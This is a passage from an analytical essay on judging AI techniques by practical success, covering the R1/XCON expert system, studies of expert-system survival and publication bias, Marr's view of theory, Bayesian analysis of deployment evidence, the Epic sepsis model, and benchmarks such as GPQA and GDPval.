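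Because of the maintenance, R1's later record, including its performance in 1987, reflects both the program and the work of the people who kept rewriting it. If nobody had updated R1 after its acceptance test, it would soon have received orders for parts that were not in its database.

### Later figures for accuracy and savings

XCON is often said to have processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98% accuracy. Interpreting that figure requires knowing who checked the orders and what they counted as an error. The acceptance test alone could produce a score of 76% or 96%, depending on the level of detail. An accuracy figure could also leave out orders that failed because somebody had entered the wrong data, although a plant would still have had to deal with them.

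The usual figure for savings is $25 million a year. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* states it as fact, without saying who made the estimate. The same passage makes two basic errors. It dates XCON's first use to 1981, a year late, and describes it as a tool to help salesmen choose parts, which was the job of a separate program, XSEL.

Large savings are still plausible. Six to nine months could pass between an order and its assembly, so if R1 found a missing part on the day of the order, Digital had plenty of time to fix the problem. But the $25 million figure lacks two things an estimate of savings needs: a baseline, such as the cost of having technical editors handle the same orders, and a deduction for the cost of maintenance.

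Digital employees also wrote much of the program's published history. Bachant worked there, and *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, a 1989 retrospective by Barker and O'Connor, presents lessons from members of the company's expert systems team. These writers had access to orders and accounts that outsiders lacked, but they were describing their own work. Their willingness to publish the program's maintenance problems counts in their favour.

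### What R1 showed about rules

Digital had tried and failed several times to automate the configuration of its computers before R1. McDermott believed these attempts failed because the task required too much detailed knowledge for conventional programming. He also doubted that conventional tools could have produced a comparable program nearly as quickly.

He may well have been right, but R1 had advantages besides its rules. Before McDermott arrived, a Digital engineer named Dick Caruso had already divided the task into steps and described the actions each required. Digital's staff then spent about three person-months compiling a complete database of parts, since no single source had all the information. A conventional program could have used both. To isolate the effect of the rules, Digital would have had to ask a second team to write a conventional program with the same material and the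 same access to experts.

The first version of R1 handled two of its subtasks with ordinary program routines, because the experts insisted that they had already explained everything relevant to them. They were wrong, and in the 1980 rewrite the developers replaced these routines with about 25 rules. This small comparison suggests that rules suited the parts of the job where experts were still supplying knowledge, although the developers also changed much else in the rewrite.

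The choice of computer mattered too. McDermott and his colleagues almost started with the PDP-11, an older line of Digital computers whose configuration problem was bigger and more serious. It had more than ten times as many parts as the VAX and less specific constraints on how they fitted together. McDermott thought that if they had started there, R1 would probably "never have found a home at Digital".

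In that case, Digital might have concluded that rules could not solve its problem. Yet according to KubeDojo, R1 was configuring at least one PDP-11 model by 1982. An early failure on the PDP-11 would have shown that the first project was too ambitious, but people could easily have taken it as evidence that the technique did not work.

R1 also needed tolerant users. McDermott recalled that the people closest to the program in its early days were mostly believers who "were willing to shut their eyes when R1 stumbled". Its spokesmen at Digital worked hard to keep expectations low, and he thought a few determined opponents could have ended the project. A less patient company might have abandoned R1 in 1980, when four in ten orders led to problem reports.

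## Did the commercial record of expert systems show whether the method was sound?

The record showed that expert systems were hard to keep in use, but not how much of that difficulty came from their rules. Most of the systems that one researcher traced from a 1987 catalogue were out of use by 1992, mainly for organisational reasons. Some of those reasons had technical causes, though, and people who worked in the industry recall problems that came directly from the method.

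### What became of the systems of 1987

Companies built the first wave of commercial expert systems in the early and mid-1980s, while R1 was growing at Digital. For *Early Expert-Systems* (1995), Gill took a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications, located an important group of the listed systems by telephone and gathered detailed information on each. Between 1987 and 1992, companies abandoned most of these systems or let them fall into disuse, while about a third continued to thrive.

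That is a loss of about one system in five each year, if spread evenly over five years. Companies also retire conventional software when they merge, change their products or buy new computers. Judging whether expert systems in particular did badly therefore requires knowing how many ordinary business programs from 1987 were still running in 1992.

The true survival rate may have been lower than a third, because a caller would have had trouble finding anyone to ask about a system if the company had closed or everyone who knew the system had left.

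Gill found that many of the short-lived systems had not failed to meet their technical or economic objectives. The most important causes of disuse were managerial:

- users did not accept the system;
- the company could not keep its developers;
- the move from development to maintenance went badly;
- the organisation's priorities changed.

A change of priorities is almost no evidence about rules as a technique. The other three causes are harder to classify. Suppose an engineer writes 800 rules for diagnosing faults in a pump and then takes another job. Her successor cannot work out which rules depend on which others, and after a year the company abandons the program. The company might truthfully report that it lost its developer, but a method that made the knowledge easier to follow might have saved the program. Users may also reject a program because its advice is poor outside a narrow range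 of cases, which is partly a technical failing.

Other research is mixed on how much management mattered. *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen, 2002) summarises a 1996 study of 130 expert systems at the chemical company DuPont. The study found no evidence that managerial backing determined success. The importance of the problem mattered, as did the characteristics of the developers and of their development software. But most of the DuPont systems were very small and had a single developer, so they may have needed less backing than a program like R1.

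### Counting published successes

A search of the literature gave much more favorable results. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 expert systems in use in publications from those years. Nearly all the papers (97%) dated from 1986 or later. Many of the systems had cut the time for a task from days to hours, minutes or seconds, and the survey concluded that expert systems had become "indispensable tools for effective management".

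Both results can be true because the two studies measured different things. Gill followed a fixed group of systems and could see which ones fell out of use. The literature survey added up reports, most of them presumably written when a system was new and its builders were pleased with it. Few people publish a second paper when their company stops using the system.

The difference can be large. If companies published papers on 40 new systems every year and each system lasted exactly two years, then after eight years the literature would describe 320 systems as being in use, but only the 80 from the last two years would still be running. The total in the literature would keep growing even though every system stopped running after two years.

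A survey of operational systems is open to both publication bias and survivorship bias. Publication bias arises when people are more likely to publish successes than failures, which makes a method look better in the literature than it is. Survivorship bias arises when someone draws conclusions only from the cases that lasted long enough to be seen. Such a survey leaves out projects that never produced a working program, and many programs that disappoint their users are never written up.

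Following a fixed group of systems removes survivorship bias after the study's starting date, but not from the way the group was formed. A project that failed in 1985 was unlikely to appear in a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications. Gill's figure therefore covers systems that had already had some success, and the share of all attempts that led to lasting use was probably smaller.

Publications can also miss successes. A bank with a good program for spotting bad loans has little reason to describe it to other banks. Mingers and Adlam (1989) searched the literature for expert systems in actual use. Organisations had started many prototypes and demonstrations in the early 1980s and expected working systems within a few years, but the search found few reports of any. Mingers and Adlam noted that unreported systems might exist.

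One literature search found few working systems in 1989, and another found 440 only a few years later. Many of the 440 may have appeared in print after 1989, and the two searches may have required different proof that a system was in use. Counts from this period depended heavily on such criteria. For example, Buchanan (1986), in *Expert systems*, listed about 60 systems but included those in field tests as well as routine use.

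Surveying organisations directly avoids the bias in what people publish, although those interested in a subject may be more likely to reply. *The use of expert systems in business transformation* surveyed British organisations and found very little use of the technology, often in routine roles. In a report that grew out of a survey for a British government research programme, D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins described the operational projects they found as relatively simple. They thought this simplicity could help correct executives' misconceptions about expert systems, as long as companies then moved on to more significant applications.

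Mingers and Adlam concluded that when expert systems succeeded, good software practice mattered more than the expert-system technology. If so, even an accurate count of successes would have measured the project teams' skill at least as much as the merits of the rule-based method.

### Eight systems at Nokia

Nurminen and colleagues describe eight expert systems that they and others at Nokia's research centre began building between 1986 and 1990. They picked the most influential and widely used systems, so we can't use them to estimate how often expert systems survive. The histories are useful because they include the developers' reasons for what happened to each system, which a count leaves out.

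DXCON, which configured telephone exchanges, was slow, and some operations took half an hour. Staff still used it for several hundred deliveries, until Nokia's business in fixed exchanges declined. In a survey like Gill's, DXCON would count as abandoned, even though it had done its job until the work became less important.

CabCon, which designed cables, never got beyond limited and mainly experimental use. Its rules could not produce the variety of cables customers needed. The lack of a graphical interface made this weakness in the rules worse, because engineers found it clumsy to correct CabCon's proposals by hand.

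RFT, a program for designing radio circuits, came close to being an accidental ablation because one part of it stayed in use longer than the others. It combined a graphical interface, a layer of rules that hid the details of other design tools, and design rules from experienced engineers. The layer that hid details was too inflexible and confused users. The team prototyped the design rules fairly easily but found them extremely difficult to update and maintain. The team rewrote the graphical interface for ordinary PCs, and it was still in use in 2002.

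Counting RFT as a surviving expert system would credit its rules with the success of its interface. The comparison is imperfect, because the program's original language also tied it to an expensive workstation, but it suggests that a product can outlast the technique that made it an expert system.

MATIAS, which analysed farm loan applications at a Finnish bank, gives more support to the use of rules. Its few thousand rules were difficult to check and maintain, but most of the knowledge it needed already existed in written policies and regulations, so the developers did not have to get it from experts. The bank put MATIAS into production and may still have been using it in 2002.

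### Which explanations count against rules?

The Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018) contains the transcript of a meeting where founders of expert-system companies argued about why their industry had declined. They were recalling events from about 30 years earlier, and many had a personal stake in the answer. Several blamed a lack of good chief executives. Peter Friedland, of the software company IntelliCorp, added that few young companies of any kind survive more than ten years under the same name.

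The moderator, Burt Grad, objected that the founders' explanation could not account for the decline of a whole industry. Many companies that sold relational databases (programs that store information in linked tables) had also disappeared, but the market for them became enormous. If weak managers and impatient investors were common throughout the software business, something else must have held expert systems back, such as the technique or a lack of demand.

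Of the explanations for expert systems' commercial problems, the difficulty of obtaining knowledge counts most against the technique itself. Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of the field, recalled asking the head of Fujitsu's laboratories what message to take back to the United States and being told, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." Software Memories' *AI memories*, an account by someone who followed the industry, likewise criticises the assumption that experts already had the necessary rules in their heads. Rule-based systems also made little use of large collections of data, which could have supplied knowledge that no expert could state.

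High maintenance costs like R1's also count against the technique, though less decisively. Conventional programs need updating too, but a new rule could interact with old ones in ways that were hard to trace. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, report that Digital spent more than 50 person-years developing R1 into its later form, but they had also heard that the program repaid its development cost every few months. Rules were therefore still useful, but only for problems valuable enough to pay for the upkeep.

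Bobrow and colleagues acknowledged that the method had a narrow scope. They advised choosing tasks that would take an expert an hour or two, because simpler software could probably handle anything that took a few minutes and longer tasks usually required too much knowledge. They called common sense a "tar pit" for developers and warned against problems that required understanding English or people's intentions. These limits count against the claim that rules could reproduce expertise in general, but not against using rules to check a loan application.

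In the mid-1990s, O'Keefe and Preece reported a similar division in *The Development, Validation and Implementation of Knowledge-Based Systems*. Loan approval systems had been very successful, because a program could settle routine applications and pass the others to an expert. Systems meant to guide executives through complex decisions had done badly. Users wanted to control how they reached a decision, and often looked for ways around the order the software imposed. Companies that sold general tools of this kind, such as Palladian Software, had gone out of business.

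The high cost of hardware is much weaker evidence against rules, because a method that is too expensive to run on one decade's computers may be cheap to run on the next decade's. Many early systems ran on expensive computers designed for Lisp, a programming language popular in AI research. The first version of the Dipmeter Advisor, which helped the oil-services company Schlumberger interpret measurements from boreholes, was too slow to be practical. Its developers finished a faster version for a personal Lisp machine in 1983.

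Inflated expectations are better evidence about the forecasters than about the technique. Gill mentions a prediction of a $4 billion market that was about ten times too high. Brad Allen, of the vendor Inference, told the 2018 meeting that early government spending had given companies a false idea of demand. Inference was making $1 million a month soon after it began shipping its product, but the buyers were early adopters. Many later decided the software was too expensive or that they could do the work themselves.

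Part of the decline was a change of name. O'Keefe and Preece describe how the makers of Crystal first sold it as a tool for building expert systems, then relabelled it as a rule-based programming language. When two other vendors merged to form Trinzic, their press release did not mention expert systems. Avram concluded in *Empirical Study on Knowledge Based Systems* (2005) that the technique had survived mostly inside other kinds of software. She could find few business examples to confirm this because companies no longer used the old label.

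Absorption into ordinary software is a form of success, but it can also become an excuse that no evidence could contradict, because almost every business program contains some if-then statements. O'Keefe and Preece therefore required a knowledge-based system to have, among other things, an identifiable body of knowledge separate from the procedures that reason with it. A program that passes this test is evidence for the expert-system method, while one with the same knowledge scattered through conventional code shows only that the knowledge was useful.

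### Rules and neural networks in the late 1980s

Some of the researchers who doubted that experts could state their knowledge as rules favoured neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. A survey of AI applications from the end of the 1980s, which Smith and Eckroth discuss in a 2017 article, found that nearly all were expert systems and identified no neural network in daily use.

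Someone ranking rules and neural networks by deployment would have put rules far ahead. That ranking would have been a good guide for a bank that wanted a loan-screening program within a year. A research funder who used it to judge which technique had more potential would probably have cut support for neural networks.

The order began to change within a few years. O'Keefe and Preece cite work from the early 1990s that used neural networks to predict bank failures, a problem on which rules had produced very mixed results. They still saw the networks mainly as an alternative to standard statistical methods. Banks began using neural networks to read handwritten cheques in the 1990s. The networks became the standard technique for recognising speech and images in the 2010s, and today's large language models are neural networks too.

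Backpropagation, the usual method for training neural networks with several layers, was already well known by 1986. Researchers later improved the design of the networks, but much of the progress came from more training data and faster computers. The absence of deployed networks in the late 1980s was therefore due to limited data and computing power as well as to the technique itself.

Rule-based programs benefited less from these changes. Faster computers could run them more cheaply, but people still had to gather the knowledge and keep it up to date. An observer in 1989 could have noticed this difference by asking what limited each technique, but could not have known that data and computing power would become so plentiful, or that neural networks would use them so well.

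## Is success on practical problems the decisive test of a technique?

Practical success is decisive for only some claims about a technique. One working system proves that the technique can be part of a solution to a real problem, but it is usually weak evidence that the technique is better than its rivals. Ranking techniques by practical success in the late 1980s would have put neural networks last. Still, many researchers have had good reasons for wanting to settle their arguments by testing techniques on practical problems.

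### The case for practical problems as the judge

A researcher who invents a test problem can leave out whatever the method handles badly. Stefik, Aikins and colleagues (1982) wrote in *The Organization of Expert Systems*, a tutorial for people who built such programs, that AI researchers used expert systems as "a reality test". The tutorial starts with the simplest design, which searches through every possible solution. It works only if the data and knowledge are reliable, nothing changes over time, and there are few solutions to consider. Stefik and colleagues observed that most real tasks did not meet these conditions, although people who had not looked closely at problem solving thought most problems did.

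A program that monitors a patient on a breathing machine receives noisy readings that change by the minute, and whether a reading is alarming depends on the circumstances. In fault-finding, one fault can hide the symptoms of another, and the measuring instrument may itself be broken. Some diagnostic programs avoided part of this difficulty by assuming that there was never more than one fault, but equipment brought to a repair shop may have several.

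Small problems can also hide how quickly a search grows. Stefik and colleagues calculated that a program that took 25 milliseconds to consider each solution could consider about 3.6 million in a day, which is the number of ways to order ten parts. At that speed, a demonstration with six parts would take 18 seconds, but a job with twelve would take more than four months.

Practical problems also make it harder for researchers to fool themselves. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976; not the McDermott who developed R1) ridiculed several of his field's bad habits. One was giving parts of a program names like UNDERSTAND, which describe what the researcher hopes the program does. He suggested a meaningless name such as G0034, so the researcher would have to convince people that G0034 did some part of understanding.

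Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, found the same habit in the names of benchmarks. When programs beat human scores on tests named after reading or answering questions, journalists wrote headlines saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading. The tests covered only very limited versions of those skills.

Another of the habits, as Ireson-Paine summarises it in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, is to identify the faults in version 1 of a program and then behave as if version 2 were already written, which discourages anyone else from working on the problem. A customer waiting for version 2 would notice that it had not arrived. Similarly, staff at the Digital plant that complained about R1 did not need an opinion about rules to see that they could not use some of the diagrams.

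Meaningness' *How should we evaluate progress in AI?*, an essay by someone who worked in the field in the 1980s, describes AI research without such pressure. A typical paper reported that a program had produced the right output for three small inputs, then made large claims about learning or reasoning. When researchers finally tested the theories behind these programs strenuously, nearly all proved false.

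Researchers in machine learning, in which programs learn from data, put much more weight on measurement, but their measurements often had little to do with practical use. In *Machine Learning that Matters*, Wagstaff (2012) examined 148 research papers and found that 39% used artificial data and 37% used the standard collection kept at the University of California, Irvine. Hardly any of the researchers who used the Irvine data were experts in the subjects it came from, and reviewers did not ask which kinds of error were common. Without that knowledge, it is hard to say whether a score is good, since 95% accuracy is fine for sorting holiday photographs but terrible for matching blood donors.

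A shared problem can also settle disputes between rival schools. *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, describes one such dispute. Some researchers built human knowledge into their programs, while others relied on general methods of search and learning that improve as computers become faster. The general methods eventually worked better in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Many researchers had thought brute-force search was the wrong way to play chess, and that view lost out only after a computer beat the world champion.

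### The case for understanding

David Marr, who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought a working program was only part of a scientific result. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Personal View*, Marr (1977) distinguished what a program has to compute, and why, from how it does so. He called an account of the "what" and "why" the theory of a computation. One of his examples was the Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a musical chord into its frequencies. Mathematicians understand the transform independently of the procedures for computing it, and the best procedure depends on the hardware.

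Marr thought a result in AI required isolating a problem, formulating a theory of it, constructing a procedure and demonstrating in practice that the procedure worked. He valued the theory most because nobody would have to work it out again. A large program that solves a problem without a theory may hide the crucial decision among hundreds of minor ones, so that nobody notices a simpler solution.

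Marr accepted that some problems might have no neat theory. He suggested protein folding as an example, because many forces act on the molecule at once and most of them matter at some stage. The simplest description of the solution might then be the whole set of interacting processes. The only virtue of such a solution may be that it works, so Marr wrote that "it is interesting only if it does".

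AlphaFold2, which won its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, is a good example. It predicts protein structures with a neural network but does not provide a short theory of how proteins fold. Biologists rely on it because its predictions are accurate. On Marr's view, practical performance is therefore the right way to judge AlphaFold2, but not the Fourier transform.

He also warned that a theory can predict well and still be the wrong explanation. Béla Julesz had proposed that people's ability to tell two textures apart depends on simple statistics, such as how the brightness of one point relates to that of another. The theory fitted much of the data, but Julesz himself found textures that differed in these statistics and still looked the same.

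Marr applied this thinking to production systems, programs made of if-then rules, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had used to model human thought. He thought they mimicked human problem solving without explaining it, and were badly designed and hard to use as a programming language. About three years later, Digital began using R1, a production system. R1's success counts against his complaint about the language, at least until its rules became hard to maintain. It doesn't affect his main criticism, because a factory does not need its software to think as people do.

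Understanding why a technique works also helps researchers decide what to try next. Suppose a route planner cuts a delivery company's fuel costs by 8%, and its developers hope to sell it to an ambulance service. If the saving came from grouping nearby addresses, the planner will not help ambulances, which usually make one urgent trip at a time. The 8% figure doesn't show where the saving came from, but the developers could find out in an afternoon by giving the planner one address at a time, or by replacing the grouping method with a crude one.

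Even when a score is correct, researchers can credit it to the wrong cause. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes a series of papers on neural networks that predict text, all of which credited their improvements to new network designs. When Melis and colleagues tuned the settings of all the networks with equal care, a standard design that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best.

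*Using AntiPatterns to avoid MLOps Mistakes* (2021), a guide to common errors in machine-learning projects, calls this "bad credit assignment". According to the guide, gains usually come from clever problem framing, data preparation or tuning rather than from the new design the researchers describe, so a company that copies the design but ignores the tuning will be disappointed.

Another objection is that a field that judges all its work by one rule loses ideas that would have mattered later. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*. They borrow the term "exaptation" from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one purpose and later served another. For instance, bones in the jaws of early mammals' ancestors became part of the middle ear.

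Techniques have similar histories. Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis on numerical errors contained the mathematical core of backpropagation but did not mention neural networks. Engineers designed graphics chips to draw images quickly, and the chips later made it practical to train large networks. LSTM, the 1997 network design that won the comparison by Melis and colleagues, attracted little attention for a decade because another method did better on the benchmarks of the time. It later powered voice assistants.

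Lotfi and colleagues criticise benchmarks, not deployment. But a rule that only deployed techniques deserve support would have put LSTM at an even greater disadvantage, since a new technique can usually be tested on a benchmark years before anyone can build a product with it.

### How each side can answer the other

Supporters of practical tests can point out that all these neglected ideas eventually succeeded in practice, which is how we know they were worth keeping. The examples also suffer from survivorship bias, because nobody has counted the unfashionable ideas that researchers worked on for decades without success.

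Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe the discoveries a field has missed. They compare this to conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will matter. This is a good argument for funding a variety of research, but it gives a hospital no reason to buy an unproven program. Practical results should count for much more in choosing a technique to use this year than in choosing which techniques to study over the next twenty years.

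Sutton's history supports the same distinction. He observed that building in human knowledge usually helps at first, but that progress then levels off. A funder who judged by early results would therefore have chosen the approach that later fell behind. His history is evidence that practical success is a good test in the long run, but that is little help to anyone who has to decide now. Two of his examples, chess and Go, are also games with fixed rules, unlike the untidy problems that Stefik and colleagues had in mind.

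People can simplify real problems too. Developers choose which problems to attempt, and MYCIN and R1 both benefited from a favourable choice. A company can then simplify the problem further by hiring a clerk to clean up the data or by sending awkward cases to a person. If the project succeeds, outsiders may not hear about this human help.

The reality test was valuable largely because researchers studied why programs struggled. Stefik and colleagues organised their tutorial around the assumptions that real tasks violated, and recommended a different design for each. They could not have written it from just a list of which programs had succeeded or failed.

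Supporters of practical tests can also fairly reply to Marr that a beautiful theory can be false. Marr largely agreed. He required a practical demonstration, and he criticised well-known early programs for being too simple to count as theories and performing too poorly to be useful without a theory behind them. He disagreed with people who think a demonstration is enough. MYCIN's developers, who called sufficiency a weak claim, would have agreed with him.

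### What one success should do to a belief

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It can show how much a successful deployment should change someone's mind. Let H be the claim that a technique is better than its rival for a certain kind of problem, and let S be a successful deployment of a system that uses it:

P(H | S) = P(S | H) × P(H) / [P(S | H) × P(H) + P(S | not H) × P(not H)]

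Here P(H) is the probability of the claim before the deployment, and P(H | S) is its probability after the deployment succeeds. P(S | H) is how often such deployments succeed when the claim is true, and P(S | not H) is how often they succeed when it is false.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone starts with P(H) at 50%, and deployments succeed 35% of the time if the technique is better than its rival and 25% of the time if it is not. Both rates are low because companies abandon many systems for reasons unrelated to the technique, as Gill found with the expert systems of 1987.

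Given 100 projects in which the technique is better and 100 in which it is not, on average 35 of the first group and 25 of the second would succeed. Of these 60 successes, 35 (58%) involve a better technique. The successful deployment therefore raises the probability that the technique is better only from 50% to 58%.

An ablation can be much more informative. Suppose the developers replace the technique in the finished system with its rival and keep everything else the same. Suppose also that performance drops clearly in 80% of such experiments if the technique is better than the rival, and in only 10% if it is not. A clear drop then raises the probability that the technique is better from 50% to 80/90, or 89%.

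The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two rates, which is 1.4 for the deployment and 8 for the ablation. The table shows the same calculation for some other results, each time starting from 50%. The calculation assumes that the six deployments are independent.

| Result | Rate if the technique is better | Rate if it is not | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deployment succeeds | 35% | 25% | 58% |
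| One deployment fails | 65% | 75% | 46% |
| Six deployments out of six succeed | 0.18% | 0.02% | 88% |
| Performance drops in the ablation | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| No clear drop in the ablation | 20% | 90% | 18% |

In this example, a failed deployment is even weaker evidence than a successful one. Six independent successes in a row provide about as much evidence as one good ablation.

However, the ablation is only this informative if the developers treat the rival fairly. Suppose they spent a year tuning the system around their own technique and give the rival one day. Performance might then drop in 60% of the experiments even when their technique is no better. If it drops in 80% when their technique is better, seeing a drop raises the probability that it is better only to 57%, slightly less than after a successful deployment. Melis and colleagues corrected essentially this mistake.

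Ablations also leave out much of what a deployment tests, such as whether users will accept the system. Lipton and Steinhardt recommend ablations but add that ablation is "neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method". *Using AntiPatterns to avoid MLOps Mistakes* suggests that researchers who cannot run one should measure what kinds of error the system makes and how well it performs when conditions change.

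### How to learn more from a deployment

The 35% and 25% in the example are close together because many things besides the technique affect whether a deployment succeeds. The people who plan a deployment can widen the gap.

A baseline helps by holding constant some of the other things that affect the result. If a company runs the new technique in one warehouse and its rival in a similar one, with equally enthusiastic managers, equally good staff and interfaces, and equally clean data, those factors can't explain a difference in performance. Suppose the new technique comes out ahead in 70% of such comparisons when it is better and in 30% when it is not. If we start out thinking there is a 50% chance that it is better, a win raises that to 70%.

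Success at several sites is stronger evidence than success at one, because good luck and unusually skilled staff are unlikely to be present everywhere. But the successes count as separate evidence only if they have separate causes. If the same consultants install the system at six sites and keep it from failing each time, the six successes are mostly evidence of the consultants' skill.

The record has to include failures too. Suppose a vendor describes three successful deployments. Under the invented rates, these would raise the probability from 50% to 73%. If the vendor then discloses seven failures at other sites, the probability returns almost exactly to 50%, because three successes in ten is midway between the 2.5 expected from a poorer technique and the 3.5 expected from a better one.

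Predictions made in advance add evidence because a specific prediction is unlikely to come true by accident. The developers of a configuration program might predict that it will reduce errors on orders with more than 100 parts but make no difference to small ones, because its technique deals with interactions between parts. Suppose this pattern appears 30% of the time if the technique is better and 5% of the time if it is not. The pattern would be less likely in the second case if, for example, any benefit came from extra staff training, which should help with orders of every size. If the pattern appears, the probability that the technique is better rises from 50% to 86%.

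The developers have to write down the prediction before they see the results. Otherwise, they could keep dividing up the orders in different ways until they found a group that had improved by chance, then invent a reason for it.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic's sepsis warning model shows how little wide adoption can prove. Hundreds of US hospitals had installed it by 2021. That year, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, which checked the model's scores for about 38,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. About 7% of those stays involved sepsis.

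One of their measures was the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would give 50%. Epic had reported 76 to 83%, but the Michigan team found 63%. At the alert threshold they studied, about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

Wong and colleagues also checked whether the model identified patients whom doctors had missed. Among roughly 2,550 patients with sepsis, it flagged 183 who had not received antibiotics promptly. It raised alerts on almost 7,000 hospital stays in total, so staff would have had to respond to alerts on about 38 stays to find one of these patients.

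The hospitals had a reason to adopt the model regardless of its accuracy, because it was part of the records software they already used and could read the patients' data without anyone typing in answers. MYCIN, by contrast, did well in tests but had no link to the hospital's other computers. Ranking the two programs by adoption would mostly have compared how well they fitted into a hospital's routine.

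Epic revised the model in 2022 and began advising hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. The Michigan figures come from the earlier version and therefore may not apply to the revised one.

Later research on the original model also suggested why its scores could mislead. In 2024 another Michigan team, Fahad Kamran and colleagues, published *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. When they counted only the scores from before doctors began acting on a suspicion of sepsis, the model did about as well as random guessing. Some of its apparent skill had probably come from signs in the records that doctors already suspected sepsis. Researchers could not have seen this from an overall accuracy figure, but Marr's emphasis on "why" would lead them to look for this kind of problem.

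The model may still have helped some patients. In 2022, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues published a randomised trial of about 600 patients in a Cleveland hospital's emergency department. Doctors and pharmacists could see the model's warnings for half of the patients. These patients typically received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital over the following four weeks.

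The two Michigan studies measured the model's predictions, while the Cleveland trial measured what happened when staff received the warnings. A mediocre prediction can be useful if it prompts a pharmacist to check on a patient in a crowded emergency department. The trial took place at one hospital and tested the warnings together with the pharmacists' response, so it does not show that the model would help on an ordinary ward or without the pharmacists. The trial is still much better evidence of benefit than the number of hospitals that had installed the model, because it had a comparison group.

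### Which claims practical success can settle

We can also use Bayes' rule to tell when success is decisive. Success is sufficient to establish a claim if it could happen only when the claim is true, and necessary if the claim cannot be true without it. Otherwise it is at most suggestive, and its strength as evidence depends on the ratio of the success rate when the claim is true to the rate when it is false. In the table, success means that a system works on real cases in real use.

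| Claim | Role of practical success | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A system using this technique can do this job | Sufficient | The system has done it, at least with that staff and upkeep |
| This system benefits the people who use it | Necessary but not sufficient | A comparison must show that they would have done worse without it |
| A method with no theory behind it is valuable because it works | Necessary | Working is the only virtue its supporters claim for it |
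| This technique is better than its rival | Suggestive | The staff, the data or the interface may explain the success |
| This technique will work under new conditions | Suggestive | The evidence is stronger if the earlier sites differed from one another |
| This technique has more potential than its rival | Suggestive | The rival may be waiting for more data or faster computers |
| This technique explains how people solve the problem | Very weakly suggestive | A program can get the same answers in a different way |

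Failure in practical use is decisive only against claims that require success. A system that does not work in use does not benefit its users in its present form, and its developers have to change or withdraw it. The failure does not prove that the technique is unsuitable for the job, because a different team might succeed with it on an easier version of the problem, as R1's developers did by starting with the VAX.

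## Which tasks make a practical test of a general-purpose system?

Real use can show that a system does its job, provided that people agree on what the job is. R1 had only one job, so its developer could define success in advance. A large language model has no single intended use. The same model may draft a lease, debug a program and explain fractions to a child, and success at one of these tasks is weak evidence that it will succeed at the others.

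Testers of a general-purpose model have to choose which tasks to include, how much weight to give each, and what counts as finished. For R1, the orders at Digital's plants largely settled the first two choices, because they arrived in the proportions that mattered to the company. For a general-purpose model, Burden and colleagues distinguish tasks that arise in real operation, tasks sampled to represent real use, and tasks that testers design.

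### Exam questions

GPQA, a well-known exam for language models, consists of multiple-choice, graduate-level science questions written by specialists. A program compares the model's choices with an answer key. According to R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*, an article on Stanford University's yearly survey of AI, experts who checked the questions scored 81.2%, and the best model reached 93% in 2025.

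Exams like this cost little to run, and every model faces the same questions. But a score can be too high if the questions have leaked into the model's training data, and no job consists of answering multiple-choice chemistry questions. The article also reports that the best systems scored below 20% on a test of reproducing published research in astrophysics. Reproducing a paper takes many steps, and a mistake in one can ruin the rest.

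Studies of clinical AI also rely heavily on exam questions. Nearly half of the more than 500 studies in the Stanford survey used exam-style questions, and only 5% used real clinical data.

### Professional work graded by experts

OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to test AI systems on tasks closer to paid work. To choose the tasks, the researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Within each, they picked the occupations that earn the most in total wages and consist mainly of computer work, which gave them 44.

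Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with files, and a finished product made by a professional. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote from a price list. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

Other professionals in the same occupation graded the work by comparing the model's version with the human's, both unlabeled. The blinding was imperfect because Grok's work occasionally included the model's name. Each comparison took over an hour, and two graders agreed 71% of the time.

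In the original study, graders rated the best model's work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9% by mid-2026.

These percentages combine wins and ties, which affects how models compare. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives figures for two versions of GPT-5.2. One won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%, while the other won 50% and tied 21%. The first version leads by 3 points if ties count as successes and by 10 points if they do not.

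Work that loses a comparison can still be useful. When other experts reviewed the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They called it "bad" or "catastrophic" in about 29% of their ratings and preferred it to the human's in 23%.

The graded set has 220 tasks, five for each occupation, so an occupation with few workers counts as much as one with millions. The set also covers only 14% of the tasks that the US Department of Labor lists for these occupations. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) sampled more than 6,000 tasks from the same government database and collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, but it included only text-based tasks that a language model could plausibly help with.

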